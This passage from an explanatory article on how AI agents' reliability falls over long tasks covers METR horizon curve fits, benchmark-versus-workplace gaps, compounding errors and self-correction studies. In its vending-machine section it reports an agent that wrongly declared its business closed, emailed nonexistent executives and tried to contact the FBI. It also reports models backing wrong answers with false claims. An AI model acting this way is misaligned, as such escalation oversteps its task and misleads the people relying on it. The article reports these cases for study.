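The people METR tested did not follow an exponential curve. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord also offered a statistical explanation. The human curve combines people of different ability, and such a mixture falls more slowly than an exponential even if each person's own curve is exponential.

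### A falling chance of failure

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines and patients survive over time:

p = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

A larger scale λ stretches the curve towards longer tasks. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k − 1), so the shape k determines how it changes during a task. When k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. With k = 0.6, for example, the chance of failing in the next minute is 60% lower after ten hours than after one.

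Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin. This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Most of the models had a k of about 0.6, with little change from older to newer ones. Progress had come almost entirely from increases in λ, which lower the hazard rate by the same proportion at every point in a task.

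For people, k was about 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would succeed on 31% of tasks four times as long as that horizon, and the agent on 20%. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, the agent would be ahead, by 84% to 74%. For a given horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. The human figures again combine people of different ability, so the lower success rate on short tasks doesn't mean that people make careless mistakes on simple work.

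The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. The table shows what three curves predict for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The log-logistic curve is METR's, with the 80% horizon set to a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same ratio as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | Success on a 40-hour task | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
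| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 20% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | half a minute |
| Log-logistic | 20% | 2.5 hours | 1.1 hours | 6 minutes |

The 99% horizons come from

T₉₉ = T₅₀ × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

The term in brackets is about 0.0145. With k = 1, the result is 0.145 hours, or nearly nine minutes. With k = 0.6, the exponent is 1.67 and the result is 0.00086 × 10 hours, or 31 seconds.

How long users will have to wait for higher reliability also depends on which curve is right. For agents to reach 99% success on tasks they now complete half the time, the horizon must double about six times if the hazard rate is constant, and about ten times if k is 0.6. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take just under two years in the first case and about three in the second, provided the pace continues and the shape of the curve stays the same.

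### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted only slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are nearly the same where most of the data lie but differ at the ends. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull fits as under the log-logistic fits. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

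For 100 different six-minute tasks, the log-logistic curve predicts that the agent in the table will fail one, and the Weibull curve predicts about four. Two or three faulty tasks would be enough to account for the difference, and METR's clean-up in January removed 15 tasks and changed 53. Running the same tasks more often would not help much, because repeated runs measure how the agent does on those tasks, not on others of the same length. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, but the growth rate doesn't determine its current length.

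A falling hazard rate also may not mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Hamilton's curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, and counts the difference as failures that happened in between, rather than recording when agents fail within a task.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could by itself make the hazard rate fall, just as a mixture of easy and hard questions makes the error rate per token fall. If half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 40 hours, the combined hazard rate falls from about 36% an hour to about 2% by the tenth hour, although the rate for each kind is constant. Ord pointed out this possibility in 2025, before Hamilton's analysis, and it has not been ruled out. An earlier finding by Sinha and colleagues makes it more plausible. Their models made more mistakes per step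 the longer they kept a running total, and the steps were all of the same kind, so there were no easy tasks to lower the average hazard rate.

Recording when each fatal mistake happens, or testing the same kind of work at many lengths, would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone does this for METR's tasks, k = 0.6 is a reasonable description of how success varies across them, but weak evidence that an agent nine hours into a job is less likely to make a fatal mistake in the next minute than one that has just started.

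### Models that change places

If success falls at different rates for different models, the best model for short tasks may not be the best for long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested this with ten openly downloadable models and 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks fell into four groups by how long they would take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two kinds of agent software, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

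Some models ranked several places higher or lower on tasks that take people more than two hours than on the medium tasks, which take 5 to 30 minutes. A firm that picked a model by its score on the medium tasks could therefore pick the wrong one for longer work.

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for the subtasks an agent completed. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. How long a document task takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model, perhaps because people spend much of that time reading, which a model does in seconds. METR also expects horizons to differ between fields, by several powers of ten across all economically valuable work.

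They also divided the variance of success on long tasks by the variance on short ones, and found ratios of at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middling ones. They call a high ratio a sign of capability, but much of the difference may come from the formula for variance. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and it is largest when p is 50%. Variance would therefore rise for a strong model that goes from 95% success on short tasks to 50% on long ones, and fall for a weaker one that goes from 50% to 10%.

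Khanal and colleagues also measured "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently, and found them in up to 19% of runs, with the highest rates among the strongest models. Their detector flags a sudden rise in the variety of tools an agent uses over five steps. It would not flag an agent that repeats one failed command, as GPT-4 often did, because that agent uses only one tool. They suggest that strong models melt down more because they attempt more ambitious plans. Giving the agents a memory of earlier steps did not improve the partial-credit score on long tasks for any of the ten models.

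### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and mostly have answers that a program can check. Work inside a company is rarely like this, and there are few figures on how well agents do it. Some are in OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), for which an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks from the company's own researchers. Success rates had generally risen since January at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once.

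The November post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", counted success without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If every task is treated as having the middle length of its band, the Weibull and log-logistic curves through the October rates both reach 50% success at a task length of about 2.2 hours. This rough horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, though METR's figure is for the best public model and OpenAI's is for whatever its researchers were using.

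Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% success and finds a larger gap. Naam estimates that the horizons benchmarks suggest are 33 times as long as the real one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Another of Naam's estimates, for the most advanced models in September, puts the gap with OpenAI at 133 times. The figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes. Extending the curves through the October rates gives 10 minutes with the Weibull and 16 with the log-logistic, so 12 minutes is plausible, though it is far below the lengths in the table.

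The benchmark side of the comparison is weaker. Naam estimated the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's measurements. The estimated 80% horizon for September was 26.7 hours, whereas METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is between a quarter and a fourteenth of METR's figure, as it was for earlier models, it is between about two and seven hours, or 10 to 34 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The ratio of 33 is therefore at the top of the plausible range, and METR's measurements do not support 133.

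Naam also argues that workplace horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasts predict. The four rates in the table aren't enough to show whether this is true, because the estimated growth depends on which curve is fitted to them. Between March and October, the 80% horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes with the log-logistic curve, but from 3 to 10 minutes with the Weibull. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the success rate understates the progress.

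Some of the gap comes from differences in measurement. METR's human times come from people who are new to the task, and METR says someone familiar with the work would usually be faster. The same job may count as four hours at METR and one at OpenAI. OpenAI also counts a task as unsuccessful if a researcher had to step in, even when the result was good. Other differences reflect real weaknesses in the agents. METR found that they did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

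In an addendum, Naam answers the objections that the index is a poor basis for estimating horizons, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of those at OpenAI and Google, and that some workplace tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks could have a large effect. Suppose an agent has a true 50% horizon of ten hours and a true 80% horizon of two, but 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all its tasks, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. That raises the odds of success it needs on those tasks from four to one to 16 to one, and its measured 80% horizon drops from two hours to 24 minutes. Its measured 50% horizon drops only to about six and a half hours. Comparisons at 50% are therefore safer, and they show a smaller gap.

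*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its latest model, offers some support for Naam's general point in Google's case. It reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people remain involved even where agents have taken over parts of the work. The pace of research also depends on computing power and people's decisions, so this finding can't confirm a ratio of 41.

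Success inside OpenAI also varied by the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. The summary of the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls the second result a 75% failure rate, but that 75% includes any tasks that agents completed with a researcher's help.

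## How earlier errors lead to later ones

Experiments that score every step of a single task can show whether a model becomes more likely to fail as it goes on, which METR's data can't. In several of these experiments, models made more mistakes after they had already made some, although reasoning models did not show this effect in the best-controlled one.

### Trained on other people's text

In the first stage of training, a language model predicts each next token of an existing document. Even when it predicts badly, the document continues with the author's next word, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. When the model writes for a user, it continues from its own tokens instead. After a wrong token, the context may be unlike anything in the training data, or it may resemble documents by people who make that kind of mistake, in which case the most likely continuation is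 another mistake.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias. They worked with small networks that translated sentences, summarised text and captioned images.

One remedy at the time was to put some of the model's own words into the context during training, but still train it to predict the next word of the human text. Ranzato and colleagues illustrated the flaw in this method. If the human text is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method teaches the model to write "walk" again, because that is the fifth word of the human text.

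Their own method, MIXER, used reinforcement learning. The network first trained in the ordinary way, then gradually relied more on its own words. It received a reward based on how closely the finished text matched a human version. Because the reward was for the whole text, nobody had to work out the right next word after a mistake. MIXER beat ordinary training on all three tasks, even when the ordinary network used a beam search that kept ten candidate texts, which made it at least ten times slower. Developers of today's reasoning models also train them on their own output, but usually reward correct answers rather than similarity to human text.

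### Errors that grow with the square of length

Researchers in robotics had already studied the same problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered programs that learn to act by copying an expert, for example in a racing game. Suppose such a program chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into, and each step can cost at most one point. Over T steps, its expected cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

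T² × ε

The chance of making a mistake during the run is at most T × ε. After the first mistake, the car may be on the grass, where the expert never drove, so the program has no examples to copy and may get every remaining step wrong. Up to T steps may remain, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T × ε × T, or T²ε.

A follow-up, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cites a case by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

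T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

This formula fits a task such as tracking whether a light is on or off as someone presses the switch. One slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip reverses it. With an error rate of 1%, the expected numbers of mistakes are:

| Steps | Previous answer always corrected | Program builds on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
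| 100 | 1 | 28.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 |

At first, doubling the length of a run nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. In very long runs, the program is wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

Growth with the square of T is a worst case. Ross and colleagues let the program act, asked the expert what to do in the situations the program reached, and added the answers to the training data. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the expected total error of a program trained this way grows only in proportion to T. The method is hard to apply to text because, as Ranzato and colleagues noted, computing the best next word after an arbitrary string of wrong ones is rarely feasible.

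Newer theory suggests that ordinary training is less fragile than this. Language models train on the log loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities they gave to each correct token. That sum is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole sequence, so making it small limits the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the sequence. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the number of demonstrations a program needs does not grow with their length if the program can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, and if the total reward stays within a fixed range.

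No language model can represent all human writing exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token training can then pick a setting of the network whose error (the squared distance between its distribution and the true one) grows in proportion to the length of the text, even if another setting would imitate the text well at every length. They proved that no training objective that adds up scores token by token can always avoid this, and that the known method that does avoid it takes too much computation to be practical. Exposure bias is therefore possible but not inevitable, and its size in real models must be measured by experiment.

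### Defending a wrong answer

GPT-4 once answered that 9,677, which is prime, is not a prime number because it equals 13 × 745 (the product is actually 9,685). Asked in a separate conversation, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) collects many such cases, in which a model supports an earlier mistake with a false claim that it rejects when asked about it separately.

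"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" describes a test using three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions were whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 began its answer with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. A network can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token, too little to solve the harder problems of this kind, so that first word is partly a guess. The explanation that follows tends to support it, as with "walk" in the car-wash question.

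GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%. These rates are a poor measure of general ability, because every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that habitually started with the wrong answer would fail nearly all of them. In a more informative follow-up, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false supporting claims as false in new conversations, and ChatGPT 67%. A general tendency to answer "no" would also raise these figures, since all the claims were false, but GPT-4 clearly had much of the knowledge it needed.

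Raising the temperature to 0.9 barely changed GPT-4's error rate, but asking it to think step by step cut the rate to 4%. Of the 58 wrong answers that remained, 55 contained a claim that GPT-4 could recognise as false, so a mistake in the middle of the reasoning could have the same effect as a wrong first word.

### Keeping a running total

The snowballing tests used difficult questions, but Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors also lead to more errors when every step is easy and the model doesn't need to plan or recall anything from training. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the user supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

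Researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, 86% of runs would still have been free of mistakes.

Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

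Sinha and colleagues scored each step against the model's own previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the model's total is 58 when it should be 57, and the next number to add is −64, −6 counts as correct. An old mistake doesn't make later steps count as wrong, so the fall in step accuracy means the models were making new mistakes.

### Long contexts or earlier mistakes

Step accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with wrong answers. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with prepared ones in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

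Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. This decline must come from the longer context, since there were no earlier mistakes to cause it. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more wrong answers in a history of the same length. They call this additional fall self-conditioning.

When the history contained only correct answers, models of more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Wrong answers in the history made even these models less accurate. This effect, called self-conditioning, was, if anything, stronger in larger models.

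This may be because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context. That ability is usually helpful, since users can teach a model a task with a few examples. But a history of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and a model that follows examples closely will produce more wrong totals.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in agents. They went through failed runs that other researchers had annotated and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one run, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This is weaker evidence than the planted errors provide, because an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach.

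### Why reasoning models were not affected

When Qwen3 models ran in reasoning mode, their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue the context in the most likely way. The software also deleted each chain of thought after its turn, and in the chains the researchers read, the models worked on the new turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

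An experiment with the conventional model Gemma3 12B supports the second reason. The model stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context, and it did better the fewer turns they kept. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total, but it may not work for an agent reviewing a contract, which may need a definition from the first page.

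Other remedies did less. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when they wrote a chain of thought. They hadn't received the same reinforcement learning, and their earlier chains stayed in the context, so the result doesn't show which of these two differences matters more. Telling Gemma3 models to recheck the total at every turn helped at first but filled their context sooner. It hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made mistakes while rechecking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only a little.

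The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly in a single reply at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words. Reasoning models from 2025 went much further:

| Model | Words added in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

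If the error rate is constant, GPT-5 must make no more than about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps to achieve its result, and Gemini no more than about one per 540. The chain of thought stays in the context within a single reply, so deleting old chains can't explain these results. They are consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning changed how models respond to their own text, although a model that makes so few errors also has few errors to be influenced by.

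### A wrong number carried forward

A model can also carry an old error forward without making new ones. Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, process 400 ledger records one at a time with its reasoning mode off. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random token. If a code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

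The record count was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Sinha and colleagues' models did much worse at keeping a running total, but that task needs a lookup and a two-digit addition at every step, while the record count only goes up by one.

Serval then changed one of the model's earlier answers, from about step 100, to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each later step would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because the count still went up by one, but every count after the change was wrong by the user's measure. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

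With a block of irrelevant text before every message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, although the model copied codes and added numbers about as well as before. In a shorter test of 200 steps, irrelevant text caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. Adding an exact reminder of the count at every step reduced this to zero, while adding filler of the same length left 19 runs with errors. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable, and the count never recovered in five of 15 runs. All the reminders came from software that already had the true count, so a real agent would need a trustworthy record outside the model.

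Mistakes in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. They also rose when Serval counted only the steps before a run's first error of any kind, where self-conditioning could not be the cause. That comparison is based on just five late errors on each of two computers, but it agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that small models get worse with length even when their history is correct.

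### Losing the place in a long list

Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, tested larger models on the same kind of repetitive work, with much longer outputs. The models received a long list or table and had to transform every entry, for example by sorting short lists of identifiers or solving sums. Input and output together ranged from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The researchers used openly downloadable models with reasoning turned off.

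Average accuracy per entry fell by 62.8% from the shortest documents to the longest. It fell from 91% to 55% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best model, and from 72% to 4% for Falcon-H1. Accuracy also varied with the kind of work. At the longest length, DeepSeek got 96% of the sums right but only 26% of the table entries.

DeepSeek completed 41 of the 240 longest documents (17%) without a mistake, and four of the seven models tested at that length completed none. A document can have a thousand or more entries, and if errors were independent, almost none that long would be free of mistakes, even at 99% accuracy per entry. The mistakes must therefore have been concentrated in some documents. Earlier errors may have led to later ones, or some documents may have been harder than others.

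In the sorting task, as the output got longer, models kept writing correctly sorted lists even after they had stopped copying the right identifiers into them. They still followed the instruction but had lost their place in the input. Removing the number at the start of each entry cut accuracy by 64% for sorting and 66% for looking up words. Without the numbers, one skipped entry shifts everything after it, and the scoring counts all the shifted entries as wrong. Similarly, in the light switch example, a single slip makes every later answer wrong. Willette and colleagues recommend numbering the entries and splitting long jobs into smaller pieces.

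### Wrong guesses in conversation

In conversation, the first error is often a guess about something the user hasn't mentioned yet. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

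"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports on more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and school mathematics. The models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. Accuracy dropped even when the user sent only two messages. The test was lenient in one respect, because a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

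Laban and Hayashi split the loss into two parts. Aptitude, the score in a model's best runs, fell by about 16%. Unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction, grew to about 50 points. These roughly match capability and reliability as defined earlier, so most of the loss was in reliability. The models wrote long replies, filled in missing details with assumptions, offered complete solutions too early, and then relied too heavily on them when new information arrived.

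This resembles snowballing, with a premature solution in place of the wrong "yes" or "no". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was also affected, so reasoning models aren't immune to every kind of earlier error, even though the Qwen3 reasoning models were immune to wrong totals. A model in a conversation has to decide which parts of its previous answer still hold, whereas in the running-total task it can treat each turn as a fresh problem. A user can avoid that difficulty by starting a new conversation and giving all the details in one message.

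### Running a vending machine

Agents can go wrong in the same way over much longer periods. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock by email, set prices and collect the money. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens but could keep notes.

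Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory. A person ended with $844 in a single attempt. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went wrong.

In Claude's shortest run, the agent assumed an order had arrived before it had, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It then wrongly concluded that the business was about to fail, wrote to executives who didn't exist and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Each action made some sense given the one before, but the agent never went back to check whether the delivery had arrived.

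Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context became full, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause. The software was already discarding old messages, but this did not prevent the breakdowns, since 30,000 tokens could still hold a long series of recent messages that all depended on the same false belief.

These agents are nearly two years old, but long business simulations remain difficult. *AutoVend* (October 2026) gives one agent 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse, and charges for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple rule-based program for managing stock. This result is weaker evidence of compounding errors than the broken runs in Vending-Bench, because a low final score could come from an early error that derailed the agent or from poor decisions throughout.

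## Whether models notice and repair their own errors

To correct a mistake in its own answer, a language model has to notice that something is wrong, find the error, and work out the right answer. It can fail at any one of these steps while being good at the others, just as a bookkeeper can see that the columns don't balance but be unable to find the faulty entry.

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer with no outside information on whether the answer was right. External feedback provides some of what the model would otherwise have to work out. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, an error message with a line number shows roughly where, and an answer key gives the correct answer. Several early claims that models could correct themselves came from experiments in which the software signaled to the model when its answer was wrong.

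### Second thoughts that lowered accuracy

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, removed that help. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review, with up to two rounds of review.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
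| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, school mathematics | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

No model finished any test with a higher score than it started with. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions in each test, so its first drop in mathematics amounts to eight questions, but scores fell for all four models.

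GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on the common-sense questions, which are multiple choice. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards a different one. The wording of the request also mattered. Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics fell to 58% after one review when it was asked to verify its answer, and to 43.5% when it was told that the answer could be correct or incorrect. None of the three wordings tested on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

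Earlier studies had reported gains of about 7 points on the mathematics test and 15 on the common-sense test. In those studies, the software checked each answer against the key and stopped as soon as the model was right. Under these conditions, Huang and colleagues also saw GPT-3.5 rise from 75.8% to 89.7% on common sense. But stopping there kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and it could infer from each request to try again that its last answer was wrong. With five options per question, picking at random from the untried ones would fix half of the wrong answers within two more tries, raising the score from 75.8% to 87.9%. Nearly all of the gain could have come without any skill at correcting errors.

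Another reported gain depended on a poor first prompt. The task was to write text that included a list of required concepts, and self-correction had raised scores from 44% to 67%. However, the review prompt explained the task more fully than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full explanation in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

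### How a useful review can lower accuracy

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. It then reviews all its answers, repairing 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 5% of the right ones. It gains 3 right answers and loses 4.5, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

If a is the accuracy before the review, r the share of wrong answers repaired and s the share of right answers spoiled, then

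accuracy after review = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

The review helps only if a is less than r / (r + s), which is 85.7% in this example. A model that started at 50% would rise to 62.5% with the same review. If the rates stayed the same over many rounds, both models would end up at 85.7%, because the final level depends only on the two rates, as in the two-state model of recovery.

The more accurate a model is, the smaller the share of right answers a review can spoil before it lowers overall accuracy. At 99% accuracy, a review that repairs 30% of errors does harm if it spoils more than about 0.3% of right answers. The earlier studies compared each answer with the key, which ensured that no right answers were spoiled, so any repair counted as a gain.

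### Finding the faulty step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and repairing errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains of thought from PaLM 2, a Google model, working on five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first mistake in each chain. In one, the model left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step while sorting four words alphabetically.

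People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right location, or correctly found no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases. Asking about each step separately gave GPT-4 its best overall score. Across the models, however, it also produced more false alarms in reasoning chains without mistakes, probably because each extra question was another chance for a false alarm.

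For the repair test, the software gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake. The model rewrote that step until it differed from the original, then continued from there. Tyen (2024) points out in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* that knowing where a mistake is differs from knowing the right answer. Rewriting from the first mistake repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the software picked a step at random. It also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong.

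Giving the model the location of its mistake clearly helped, but the paper's title overstates the result, because on every puzzle most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Some chains of reasoning may have contained a further mistake, and the model had only one chance to make a repair. Tyen and colleagues also calculated how repair would change other starting levels of accuracy. On a puzzle about tracking objects as people swap them, it would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The estimate of the harm is rough because it is based on three out of 45 correct answers becoming wrong.

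GPT-4 was checking another model's work for mistakes, so a bias toward its own text can't explain its low score. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models also struggled to find errors in students' mathematics, even when they could see a correct solution.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research up to May 2024 and also concluded that the difficulty lay in producing feedback rather than acting on it. Models could improve their answers if they had reliable feedback, but for general tasks the survey found no convincing case of a model doing so with feedback it had produced from a prompt alone. Many of the positive results came from studies that used the answer key or a weak prompt for the first answer.

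The exceptions were tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A model listing politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues also found that training could teach models to correct themselves, though the methods they reviewed often needed more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

### The same error in someone else's words

Models can overlook an error in their own reply that they would correct in a user's message. For Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, the software planted errors such as "1 + 1 = 3" in two places. In one condition the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continued. The wording was identical. Tsui defines the blind spot as

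1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the user had made the error, and 20% of the time when the error was in its own reply, would have a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly downloadable models without reasoning training, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

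Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%. The models must have had the knowledge to correct most of these errors.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the example answers that developers use to train assistants, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. In five common collections, the median answer contained no words like "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. The training experiment is better evidence of a cause than the word counts, because it changed the model's behaviour.

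But the two conditions differ in where the error appears in the conversation as well as in who made it. A model continuing its own reply can stop after "The answer is 3", while a user's message calls for a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of speaker and position. "Wait" may work partly because it makes stopping there unlikely. Because every question in the benchmark contains an error, the results don't show how many right answers a model would change to wrong ones after "Wait".

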